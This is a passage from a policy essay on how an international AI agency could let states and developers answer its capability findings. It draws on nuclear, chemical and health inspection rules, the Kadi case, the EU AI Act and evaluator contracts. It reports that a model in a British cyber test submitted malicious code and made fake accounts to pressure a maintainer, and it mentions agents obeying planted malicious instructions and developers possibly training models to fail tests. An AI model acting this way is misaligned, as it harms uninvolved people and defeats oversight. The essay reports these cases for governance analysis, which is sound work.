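After a routine inspection, the inspected state has no right to change the report's wording, but every reader of the report also sees its objections. After a challenge inspection, the state may get the text changed, and readers of the final version may not learn of the change, although other members receive the state's assessment of the report. An AI agency should let the assessed state correct a draft, so that simple errors can be fixed before publication. It should also publish a list of the changes it made at the state's request, because otherwise a powerful government could get a finding softened in private.

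### Forty-eight hours at the WHO

The WHO has the least time to wait for a state's reply, because an outbreak can spread in the meantime. The current text of the International Health Regulations, which the WHO says has been in force since 19 September 2025, gives the affected state several short opportunities to respond. If the WHO hears of a possible emergency from someone other than the government, it must ask the government to verify the report, and the government has 24 hours to send at least an initial reply.

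If the director-general thinks the outbreak is an international emergency, he must consult the state about this preliminary view. If they agree, he asks the Emergency Committee only what to recommend to governments. If they don't agree within 48 hours, he must also ask the committee whether there is an emergency. The state can present its views to the committee, and the director-general must send it the date and agenda in advance, but the state may not ask to postpone the meeting to prepare. After a declaration, the state can propose ending the emergency and argue for this before the committee.

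Eleven states, including Germany and the United States, rejected the latest amendments to the regulations. Their rejection makes little difference to the right of reply, because the older text also has the 48-hour limit and the rule against postponement.

| Procedure | What the state receives | Time to answer | What happens to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, question or inconsistency | The question, and written reasons for any visit | No fixed limit | The staff consider it before they reach a conclusion |
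| IAEA, Board of Governors | A chance to reassure the board | "Every reasonable opportunity" | The board weighs it before acting |
| OPCW, routine inspection | Preliminary findings within 24 hours, final report by day 10 | Day 30 at the latest | The inspectors annex it to the report |
| OPCW, challenge inspection | Preliminary report, then a draft by day 20 | About ten days | The secretariat adopts changes at its discretion |
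| WHO, declaration of an emergency | The director-general's preliminary view | 48 hours | The committee hears the state, and the director-general decides |

### Iran's answers in 2023

A report that the IAEA's director-general sent to the board on 31 May 2023 shows that a state's replies can succeed or fail. Iran signed the additional protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force, and in February 2021 it stopped applying it provisionally. IAEA staff still kept questioning Iran and assessing its answers.

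In January 2023, inspectors took samples at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant. Some particles contained uranium enriched to 83.7%, which is close to weapons grade and well above the level Iran had declared. At a meeting on 19 March, Iran offered an explanation and additional data. Eleven days later, the IAEA wrote that the information was "not inconsistent" with the explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage.

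The site near Abadeh, which the IAEA calls Marivan, took much longer to resolve. Inspectors sampled it in August 2020 and found particles of depleted uranium in one of its two areas. Iran said that a foreign organisation had run a mine there in the 1960s and 1970s. In March 2023 it added that the mine's chemical laboratory had stood exactly where the inspectors took their sample, and that the miners' instruments might have left the particles. On 27 April the IAEA accepted this as a possible explanation and declared the matter "no longer outstanding at this stage".

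Iran's other answers were less successful. Iran said that two bunkers in Marivan's other area, an outdoor test site for explosives, had mainly sheltered a bomb disposal unit. The IAEA found this "not technically credible" and noted that Iran had provided no evidence for its answers about the explosives tests there. It stood by its assessment that Iran had carried out explosive experiments in preparation for using nuclear material and neutron detectors, though it found no indication that nuclear material had been used in that area. In a separate dispute over uranium missing from Iran's accounts, Iran sent revised accounts on 30 April. The IAEA rejected them on 11 May because Iran had not based the new figures on sound measurements.

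The staff seem to have asked whether each answer fitted the physical evidence. Proof that the miners had left the uranium would have been hard to find after half a century, and the staff didn't require it. But when Iran offered only an assertion or new figures without measurements, they kept the question open. This is a reasonable standard for a reply, because an innocent state would often be unable to prove its innocence. The phrase "at this stage" also let the staff return to the matter if new evidence appeared.

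When these questions were closed, the staff were still waiting for Iran to explain uranium particles at two other places, Turquzabad and Varamin. In June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance.

AI evaluators could often test a state's explanation in cases where the IAEA could only judge whether it was plausible. Suppose an assessed state replies that a model solved the hardest tasks because it had seen the answers in training. Neither side needs to trust the other's account of the training data, because the staff can write new tasks and run the model again. If the model's score falls sharply, the state was probably right; otherwise, its explanation fails.

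### Syria's answer about Marea

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team had less success in getting a useful reply from Syria. It was investigating a sulfur mustard attack on the town of Marea on 1 September 2015, which injured at least 11 named people. On 14 February 2023 the secretariat sent Syria's representatives a diplomatic note asking for any concrete information and offering to meet at a place of their choosing. After receiving no answer, it sent another on 21 November, asking among other things about any Syrian criminal investigation of the attack. Syria replied on 11 December but, according to OPCW (2024), did not answer the team's specific queries. Syria had not answered a further note, sent in February 2024, when the team published its report two weeks later. It also continued to deny the team entry.

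The team drew no inference from this for its substantive conclusions. It relied on 20,492 files, statements from 29 witnesses and data on 30 samples, and concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that Islamic State had fired the shells. It also investigated allegations that the chemical came from a Syrian government stockpile that someone else had seized, and found no evidence for them.

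Syria had therefore refused to help with an investigation that blamed its enemy. Anyone who had taken its silence as a sign of guilt would have been wrong. A government may stay silent because it rejects the investigators' mandate, wants to protect unrelated secrets or has nobody able to answer. The team had also reported a lack of direct engagement by Syria in three earlier investigations, so the silence over Marea was not unusual.

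### Delay and tampering

Even a state that answers can make the process useless by answering slowly. The IAEA identified the particles at Turquzabad in 2019 and was still waiting for a credible explanation in May 2023. By then the director-general had reported to the board repeatedly, and in November 2022 the board had decided that Iran's cooperation was "essential and urgent". If the right to clarify has no deadline, a state can stall by using each partial answer as a reason to ask for another meeting.

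A finding about an AI model can be out of date within months, whereas uranium particles from 2003 are still evidence twenty years later. If a government could delay a finding for as long as it kept replying, the secretariat would mostly issue findings about old models.

Notice can also prompt a state to destroy evidence. According to the IAEA, satellite images from July 2019 onwards showed buildings at Marivan being demolished immediately after the agency told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad. The timing doesn't prove why Iran demolished them, but it shows the risk of revealing a concern before the evidence is secure.

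The risk is greater for AI because satellites can photograph a demolished building but not a deleted checkpoint. A developer that learned of the concern might delete the strongest version or train the model to fail that kind of test. The staff should secure a copy of the checkpoint before they tell the state what worries them. If the developer won't let the weights leave its premises, the staff could seal a copy there and record its cryptographic hash, a short code, computed from the file, that changes if anyone alters the file. This follows the order in Article 4.d for urgent cases, where the staff can get access first, then hear the state, and only then reach a conclusion.

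### Evidence from another state

A right of reply is worth little if the state can't see the evidence. In 2008 the IAEA questioned Iran about documents that described alleged work on explosives and a missile warhead. Other governments had supplied the documents and had not authorised IAEA staff to give Iran copies of much of the material. Iran called the documents forgeries, but it couldn't examine all of them, so the exchange did little to settle whether they were genuine.

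The 2023 report has a similar gap. The IAEA referred to information, including photographs, indicating that Iran may have planned in 2003 to use nuclear material at Marivan, but it didn't name the source. Governments have good reasons for this secrecy. A photograph may reveal what a satellite can see or where an informant was standing, and a government will stop sharing information if its sources are exposed.

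The accused state also has a good argument for a right of reply, because some intelligence is false. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Its staff had compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, and the form, contents and signatures didn't match. People who know what the real documents look like are often best at spotting a fake, and they frequently work for the state concerned.

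Existing rules offer two partial solutions. In a challenge inspection, the accuser must include its information in the request, which goes to the accused state. This is fair, but the standard of "all appropriate information" leaves the accuser a lot of room to withhold information, and a government with a delicate source may prefer not to request an inspection at all. Under the health regulations, the WHO must share the content of a report with states and may keep its source confidential only when it has a good reason. An AI treaty should adopt this as its normal rule.

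Sometimes the content of evidence reveals its source. If only four people have seen a memo, the developer can soon guess who leaked it. British courts face a similar problem in national security cases. They use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and challenge it on a person's behalf. Once the advocates have seen it, they usually can't discuss the case with that person, so they may not learn that the person has an alibi. An AI agency could appoint a cleared expert to do this for an assessed state, but it would be a poor substitute for showing the state the evidence.

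AI evaluators can usually do better by using intelligence as a tip and then collecting their own evidence. Suppose a government's spies report that a developer has a much stronger checkpoint than the one it submitted. The agency's staff can ask for a complete list of checkpoints, which they could reasonably request from any developer, and test the one in question. If it passes the threshold, the agency can base its finding on a test that the assessed state can examine, without having to disclose the intelligence.

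This fails if the state or the developer refuses to hand over the checkpoint. The staff should then report the refusal and say that they can't verify what the model can do. They shouldn't rely on a tip that the state cannot see to find that the model has the ability. If they did, rival governments would have a reason to plant false information, and outsiders couldn't tell when they had done so.

Secrecy also hinders the staff. The OPCW's team approached other governments that it believed held relevant material on Marea. Its access was at times limited because some of the documents were classified and some governments had court cases under way against people of interest to the team.

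### What silence can prove

International bodies already treat a state's silence in several ways. The OPCW's team drew no inference from it. The OPCW's ordinary inspectors describe the state's cooperation in their report and may note any refusal to answer, leaving readers to judge what the refusal means. The IAEA withholds its assurance. In 2023 its director-general told the board that, without credible explanations from Iran, the agency could not confirm that Iran's declarations were correct and complete. Withholding assurance is a serious consequence, but the staff can do it without saying that Iran was hiding a weapon.

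How much silence proves depends on how often an innocent state would also stay silent. Let *p* be the probability, before the staff ask, that a model has a dangerous ability. Let *a* be the chance that the state stays silent if the model has the ability, and *b* the chance that it stays silent if the model lacks it. After a silence, the probability that the model has the ability is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

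Suppose the staff initially put the probability that a state has something to hide at 40%. If states with something to hide stay silent 60% of the time and others 20% of the time, silence raises the probability to about 67%. But if this government ignores 90% of all requests, whether or not it has something to hide, the probability stays at 40%. Syria may have refused all requests on principle, in which case another refusal was not evidence either way.

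A state's silence is most informative when an innocent state could easily have answered. Providing a list of checkpoints, or the hash of the version on sale, takes little effort and reveals few secrets, so a refusal is suspicious. Refusing to provide the full training data is less suspicious, since almost any developer would resist that request. The staff should draw an inference from silence only if the request was specific, the state could have answered it, and the notice included a warning that silence might count against the state. Even then, they should use silence only to add to other evidence and never base a finding on it alone.

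Inferences from a state's silence matter less under the "cannot rule out" standard, because the doubt remains when a question goes unanswered. If the staff must show that the model more likely than not has the ability, silence could decide a close case, so the conditions above become important.

### What the treaty should say

An AI treaty should specify how the agency and the state will consult, not only that they shall, and should settle these details before any dispute over a model arises. The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty included a clause on consultation and clarification, but Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) argues that its language obscured different expectations. The same report finds from other treaties that how states pursue clarification can greatly affect how they later demonstrate and enforce compliance. The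 terms below are inferences from the three organisations' rules and from the ways replies have failed.

The staff should send the assessed state a draft finding that names the model version, the threshold and the provisional conclusion, with a numbered list of questions. Numbering makes it easy to see when a government has replied without answering any of them. When one member of the Chemical Weapons Convention directly asks another to clear up a doubt, the reply must explain how the information provided resolves the matter. An AI treaty should require the same of each answer, so that a state can't send the staff a mass of documents without explaining how they answer the question.

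**Access to the file.** The state should see the reasoning, the scores and the marking of each task. For the most sensitive material, the agency could provide a reading room on its premises where a few cleared experts from the state can study tasks and transcripts but not copy them, to keep the answers out of the next model's training data. The experts should be able to ask for the transcript of any success they doubt. The main exception to this access would be material from another government, but the agency should at least tell the state in the notice that such material exists and how much weight the staff have put on it.

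Ten days seems a reasonable starting point for the reply deadline. It matches the time the OPCW allows for comments on a draft after a challenge inspection, and experts could recheck a few dozen disputed transcripts in that time. If a release is imminent, the state should get 48 hours, as under the health regulations, and the staff could then issue a provisional finding that remains open to reply. Speed matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. As at the WHO, a state shouldn't be able to delay the finding by asking for more time to prepare, but the staff could grant one extension for a specific piece of work, such as running new tasks.

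A state's reply should still count if it arrives late. If the state finds a real error in the fourth week, the secretariat should correct the finding, because leaving a known mistake in place would only harm readers. A state that replies late would lose the power to delay the finding, but it could still have the finding corrected.

The agency should publish the reply with the finding, leaving out any secrets, and the staff should answer each point in writing. Someone outside the original team should read the reply first, since people who have spent weeks on a test are not the best judges of whether they got it wrong. A state that receives only an acknowledgement can't tell whether anyone has read its answer. Iran could at least see which of its explanations the IAEA had accepted, which it had rejected and, in most cases, why.

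## The right of reply for developers

Iran could answer the IAEA's questions about Marivan because it controlled the site and could find out who had mined there. A government usually knows much less about a powerful AI model that one of its companies has built. The developer has the weights, the training records and the logs of its own tests, and it employs many of the people who could tell whether the agency's staff ran the model properly. But treaties bind states, and a developer would have no rights under an AI treaty unless the drafters gave it some.

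In most international inspections, the state responds to the findings rather than the company. At a chemical plant, managers answer the OPCW inspectors' questions, but the state's representatives receive the preliminary findings and the state comments on them. This works partly because national officials already license and inspect chemical plants, but few governments have officials who understand a frontier model as well as its developer does.

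A treaty between states can guarantee companies a hearing. Under the World Trade Organization's Anti-Dumping Agreement, a government that wants to tax imports for being sold too cheaply must give the foreign exporters at least 30 days to answer its questionnaires. It must also tell them the essential facts before it makes a final decision. If an exporter withholds information, the government may decide on the facts it has. Only governments can bring disputes to the WTO, so exporters can't challenge a breach of these rules there themselves. An AI treaty could likewise give developers a right to be heard and leave appeals to states.

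Those exporters are dealing with a national ministry. Private parties had far more trouble getting a hearing when an international body made the decision.

### Kadi and the Ombudsperson

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, on its list of people linked to Osama bin Laden. Every UN member then had to freeze his money. The committee gave him no warning, evidence or hearing, and only a government could ask it to take him off the list. The EU carried out the freeze through its own regulation, which named him.

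Kadi couldn't sue the Security Council, so he challenged the EU regulation. The EU's lower court rejected his case in 2005, reasoning that reviewing the regulation would mean reviewing the Security Council's decisions, which it could do only for breaches of the most basic norms of international law. In September 2008 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling. The judges held that they were reviewing only the EU's act, and that every EU act must respect fundamental rights, whatever prompted it. The EU had never told Kadi why he was on the list, so he couldn't defend himself and no court could check the reasons.

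The judges accepted that advance warning would have let Kadi move his money, so they required the EU to give him its reasons with the freeze or as soon as possible afterwards. They left the freeze in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

The European Commission tried to correct this by getting a short summary of reasons from the UN committee and sending it to Kadi. It received his comments and renewed the freeze within weeks, without having seen the underlying evidence. In 2010 the General Court ruled that the Commission had respected his rights only "in the most formal and superficial sense". The Court of Justice upheld the result in July 2013. It found most of the reasons specific enough for Kadi to answer, but nobody had produced evidence for them after he denied them. It held that the authority must supply a solid factual basis for at least one reason.

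By then Kadi had left the list by another route. In December 2009 the Security Council had created an Ombudsperson to whom people on the al-Qaida list could apply for removal without a government's help. The first was Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge. The Ombudsperson spends four months gathering information from governments, then two months in dialogue with the petitioner, putting the case to them and recording their answers. Either period can run two months longer. The Ombudsperson then advises the committee on whether the information available today provides "a reasonable and credible basis" for the listing. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, almost eleven years after listing him.

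The Ombudsperson became much more powerful in 2011, when the Security Council changed how names are removed. Previously, any one of the committee's 15 members could block a removal. Now, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone takes effect 60 days after the committee finishes considering it, unless all 15 members agree to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. The Ombudsperson still can't order a removal, but a government that wants to ignore the recommendation has to do so openly.

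The Ombudsperson sees only the intelligence that governments agree to share, and people on most other UN sanctions lists can't apply to the Ombudsperson. The process takes six to ten months before the committee considers a case, and most AI models would be out of date by then. But an AI agency could copy the default. If an independent reviewer thought the agency's staff had ignored a good answer from a developer, the finding could lapse unless the staff replied to the reviewer in public within a fixed time.

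Kadi's case also matters to an AI agency because developers could copy his strategy. If the EU restricted a model because of the agency's finding, the developer could challenge the restriction in the EU's courts, and the judges would want to know what evidence supported it. If nobody in Brussels could see that evidence, the Commission would be in the same position as in 2008.

A developer's claim to fair treatment is weaker than Kadi's. He lost access to his money for a decade because of a secret accusation of financing terrorism, while a developer might lose several weeks of sales because the agency finds its model too capable. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, considered whether companies could challenge an American scheme that required approval before a model's release. They judged the due-process concerns "negligible", though they advised regulators to define what a developer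 is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. They worried more that administrative procedure would be too slow for AI. The case for hearing developers therefore rests more on accuracy than on fairness, because the agency's staff are more likely to get the finding right if they listen to the people who built the model.

### How the EU designates a model

The EU's AI Act contains the closest existing procedure to a capability finding where the other party is a company. It imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as testing the models, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. A model can enter this category in two ways, and the developer's position differs greatly between them.

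One way is automatic. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for this figure is

*training operations* ≈ 6 × *parameters* × *training tokens*

Llama-3.1 405B, which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. In the notification, the developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but it has to prove this. The Act doesn't suspend the extra duties while the Commission decides, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated,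 the model stays in the category.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. This panel has up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. It can send a reasoned alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the category. The Act does not oblige the panel to hear the developer first, which seems right for a warning that only starts an inquiry.

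To designate a model, the Commission has to weigh seven criteria: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computing power used, the kinds of input and output, test results, the reach among businesses and the number of registered users. An AI agency should leave the last two out of its capability findings and consider them when it decides how to respond, because the number of users doesn't affect whether a model can design a pathogen.

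| Stage | Time limit | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the computing threshold | Two weeks to notify the Commission | Argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk |
| Proposed designation | Normally at least 10 working days to comment | Answer the Commission's case |
| Reassessment | From six months after the designation | Offer objective, detailed and new reasons |
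| Court review | About two months from notification of the decision | Ask the General Court to annul the decision, and to suspend it meanwhile |

The ten working days come from EU product-safety law, which the AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models. In urgent cases the authority can act first and hear the company promptly afterwards. A developer might have to argue that the ten-day rule covers designation as well as later enforcement, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights separately guarantees a person or company a hearing before any individual decision that would harm them. The Commission must also give reasons for its decision.

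The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, mainly changed other parts of it, and the Commission's original proposal for the amendment did not change the designation procedure. No contested designation seems to have become public by December 2026. The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since August 2026, and the largest models exceed the computing threshold so clearly that their developers have few grounds to contest designation.

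A similar EU law, the Digital Markets Act, gives some idea of how a challenge would go. It presumes that online platforms above a certain size are "gatekeepers" with special duties. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, failed to rebut the presumption and sued in November 2023. The General Court refused to suspend the designation in February 2024 and dismissed the case in July. Eight months is fast for that court, but an AI developer might have replaced its model twice by then. For most developers, the ten working days before the decision would matter more than the right to sue after it.

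### Reports that developers can edit

Outside the EU procedure, developers reply to findings under contracts with their evaluators, and the terms of these contracts changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. Under older contracts, the company could stop publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review for METR or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led only to small changes in wording and method. But evaluators who know that a company can suppress their report may write it more gently, and readers cannot detect this.

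Anthropic gave up the veto in its next agreement with METR. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish information that would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff received access comparable to an employee's and that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

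The new approach had an early test in METR's heavily redacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to say that redacted material had been important to its findings and to state its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

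One of those conclusions went against the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had no veto, so it couldn't keep this disagreement from the public, but it could redact the information the public would need to judge who was right.

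The same episode shows why an agency should compare a developer's reply with the developer's internal documents. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said a factor above two was plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but someone who read only that would have thought the company was further from a factor of two than its own staff did.

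OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information and delay publication. The detailed terms vary.

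Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

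Transluce's pilot is shorter, at six weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

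| Agreement | What the developer can hold back | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's earlier review for Anthropic | Any part, or the whole review | What powers Anthropic had and whether it used them |
| METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether the redactions affected the findings |
| Apollo Research with OpenAI | Confidential information, and employees' statements that nobody else can establish | How redactions affected the conclusions, and which statements OpenAI declined to confirm |
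| Transluce with OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results about internal models | What access OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected the conclusions |

An AI agency couldn't accept the rule on internal models. Developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so a dangerous ability will probably appear in those models first. The rule on employees' statements is easier to defend, because an engineer may be mistaken or may be repeating gossip. Still, the company shouldn't decide whether an embarrassing fact is true. The agency's staff could treat such a statement as a lead and ask for the logs.

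How much a company needs to redact also depends on how much it shows evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported criticism that the assessors' access fell far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

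Companies also want time to act before the public hears of a problem. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI included this in the principles it published for outside assessors in September. Computer security has a similar practice. Google's Project Zero, for example, usually gives a company 90 days to fix a software flaw before publishing the details. A delay makes sense if an evaluator has found a way around a model's safeguards, because early publication would help attackers. It makes less sense for a capability finding, because a developer can't patch an ability in the same way and might just use the time to sell the model.

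Developers sometimes respond to criticism by changing their own reports. After METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, Anthropic planned changes that would address some of METR's points. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the changes, and promised another if the final wording altered its opinions. An agency could do the same, so that the developer gets credit for its corrections and readers can see what the agency's staff said before the changes.

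Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason to be stricter about redactions now than in a mature field. She argues that outsiders can hardly "verify" or "audit" claims about losing human control of AI systems while the field has no settled way to measure that risk. Scientists improve their methods by criticising each other's evidence, so hiding evidence slows that work and also weakens the particular report. Much of her argument also applies to capability findings near a threshold, where methods are disputed too.

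### Anthropic's answer to the British institute

The fullest recent exchange between a government evaluator and a developer began with an accident in July 2026, when Britain's AISI was testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, and that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations.

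AISI had asked the model to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It had left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and switched off the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI said no real-world harm had resulted.

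A developer had some obvious points to make in reply to such a report. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and thought this had pushed the models towards more creative and transgressive methods. AISI also hadn't told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. AISI published these facts itself, so Anthropic didn't have to uncover them.

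Another possible defence is that the model thought everyone involved was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by recreating the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was especially strong in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects that it is in a simulation.

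Anthropic published its own analysis on 23 October, the same day as UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. The two organisations disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were more likely to notice the test. The answer affects whether the newer models can be trusted, and readers can compare the two arguments because both were published.

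The timing also worked well. AISI published its first report on 4 August, a week after it noticed the problem, and the detailed analyses followed 80 days later. If AISI had waited for Anthropic's full answer, the public would have heard nothing until late October. The exchange concerned a model's behaviour, not whether the model had reached a threshold, but a capability finding could follow the same order.

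Anthropic's cooperation with AISI was voluntary. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company released the model in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic was retaliating. But evaluators have a reason to avoid displeasing a developer that can withhold its next model. An agency with access guaranteed by treaty could consider a developer's reply with less fear of losing access.

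### American tests of Chinese models

American and British evaluators have also tested Chinese models, whose developers publish the weights. Evaluators can download such a model and test it without asking anyone, so the developer may first learn of the test when it reads the results.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation that found several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek behind American models in performance and security. AI agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI did not include a reply from DeepSeek with its findings. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted.

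In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed leading American closed models in cyber ability. In a separate study, AISI found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro similar to leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's summaries of these results don't mention any replies from the developers.

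Developers could answer in public, and anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and try to repeat the tests. But developers can't check the marking of tasks that the evaluators keep secret. Developers may also know about mistakes in how others run their models. In 2025 Moonshot found that its Kimi K2 model made more errors when using software tools on some other companies' hosting services than on Moonshot's own, so it released a program to detect the problem. An evaluator with the same faulty setup would have underestimated the model.

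Moonshot would have a commercial reason to correct an underestimate like that, but a developer facing a treaty threshold would have a reason to keep quiet. The agency should therefore ask every developer, before testing, for a few public reference results and the settings that produced them. If the staff can't reproduce those results, they have probably set the model up wrongly.

A government's tests of a rival's products will always look partisan to some, especially when a minister uses them to promote the home industry. An international secretariat would have less of this problem, but a Chinese developer might still doubt a finding by staff trained at Western institutes. Publishing the developer's reply would let other governments compare it with the finding, and would let the staff show that they had answered the technical objections.

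### When a reply becomes a veto

A developer can turn a right of reply into an informal veto. It could redact so much that the finding persuades nobody, threaten to withhold its next model, or send new evidence the day before every deadline. A large company can also employ more specialists to dispute a finding than the agency has staff to defend it.

A developer has a reason to delay if it can sell the model while the finding is being contested. If it earns $5 million a day from the model, each extra month of argument is worth about $150 million, far more than the legal fees, so the deadline needs to bind the developer most strictly. But if the model must stay off the market until the finding is final, the developer wants a quick answer, and the deadline needs to bind the secretariat most strictly because its delays can do the developer serious harm.

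If the secretariat makes the final decision on redactions, it needs a rule about what counts as a secret. The developer should have to explain how publication would cause harm, and embarrassment or a fall in the share price shouldn't count as harm. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI contains a similar principle.

The staff should also separate corrections of fact from arguments about what the facts mean. If a developer shows that the staff tested the wrong checkpoint, the staff should correct the finding at once. If the developer argues that beating a simulated network proves little about real ones, the staff should print the argument and answer it, but they needn't negotiate the wording of the finding. If they did, a developer could trade its cooperation for a milder conclusion without anyone outside the negotiation knowing.

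A named executive should confirm that the reply is complete and consistent with the company's own records. National law could punish a knowingly false statement, since an international agency would have no power to do so. The staff could also compare the reply with what the company tells its customers. For example, a developer's claim that its model can't attack a network would be hard to believe if it advertises the model as the best in the world at finding software flaws.

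### Whether the developer should speak for itself

Many governments would prefer developers to reply only through their states. The state signed the treaty and would have to act on the finding, and a single official answer avoids contradictions. Some governments would also worry about letting a few very rich companies argue with an international body as if they were states. Under ordinary international law, a government that takes up a company's complaint may pursue, settle or drop it as the government chooses.

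This freedom is the main argument against making the state a gatekeeper. A government may have its own reasons to leave a wrong finding uncorrected, and sending technical evidence through a foreign ministry would take up several of the few days available. The developer may also want to keep some trade secrets from its own government, particularly if that government owns shares in a competitor or buys a competitor's models for its army.

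It would probably be better for the developer to reply directly on the facts and send its government a copy. The government could add comments or disagree, but it could block the reply only to protect information it had classified for national security. Formal appeals would still be left to states. This resembles the anti-dumping rules, under which exporters answer the questions but only governments bring disputes.

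A direct reply would need some support in national law. Export controls may restrict a company's right to give foreign officials technical details of an advanced model, so the treaty should oblige members to permit disclosures to the agency. But the treaty couldn't make every developer equally free to speak, because companies in the United States as well as China will be careful about contradicting their government if they depend on it for contracts, chips or permission to operate.

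The agency would also have to decide who counts as the developer. When a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of others can modify it, and one of them may add the dangerous ability. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. That test would miss a modification that uses little computing power but gives an old model a dangerous ability. A simpler rule would be for the agency to hear whoever made the version its staff tested, and to invite the original developer to comment if the finding also reflects on the original model.

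## Appeal to political organs, and the limits of review by courts

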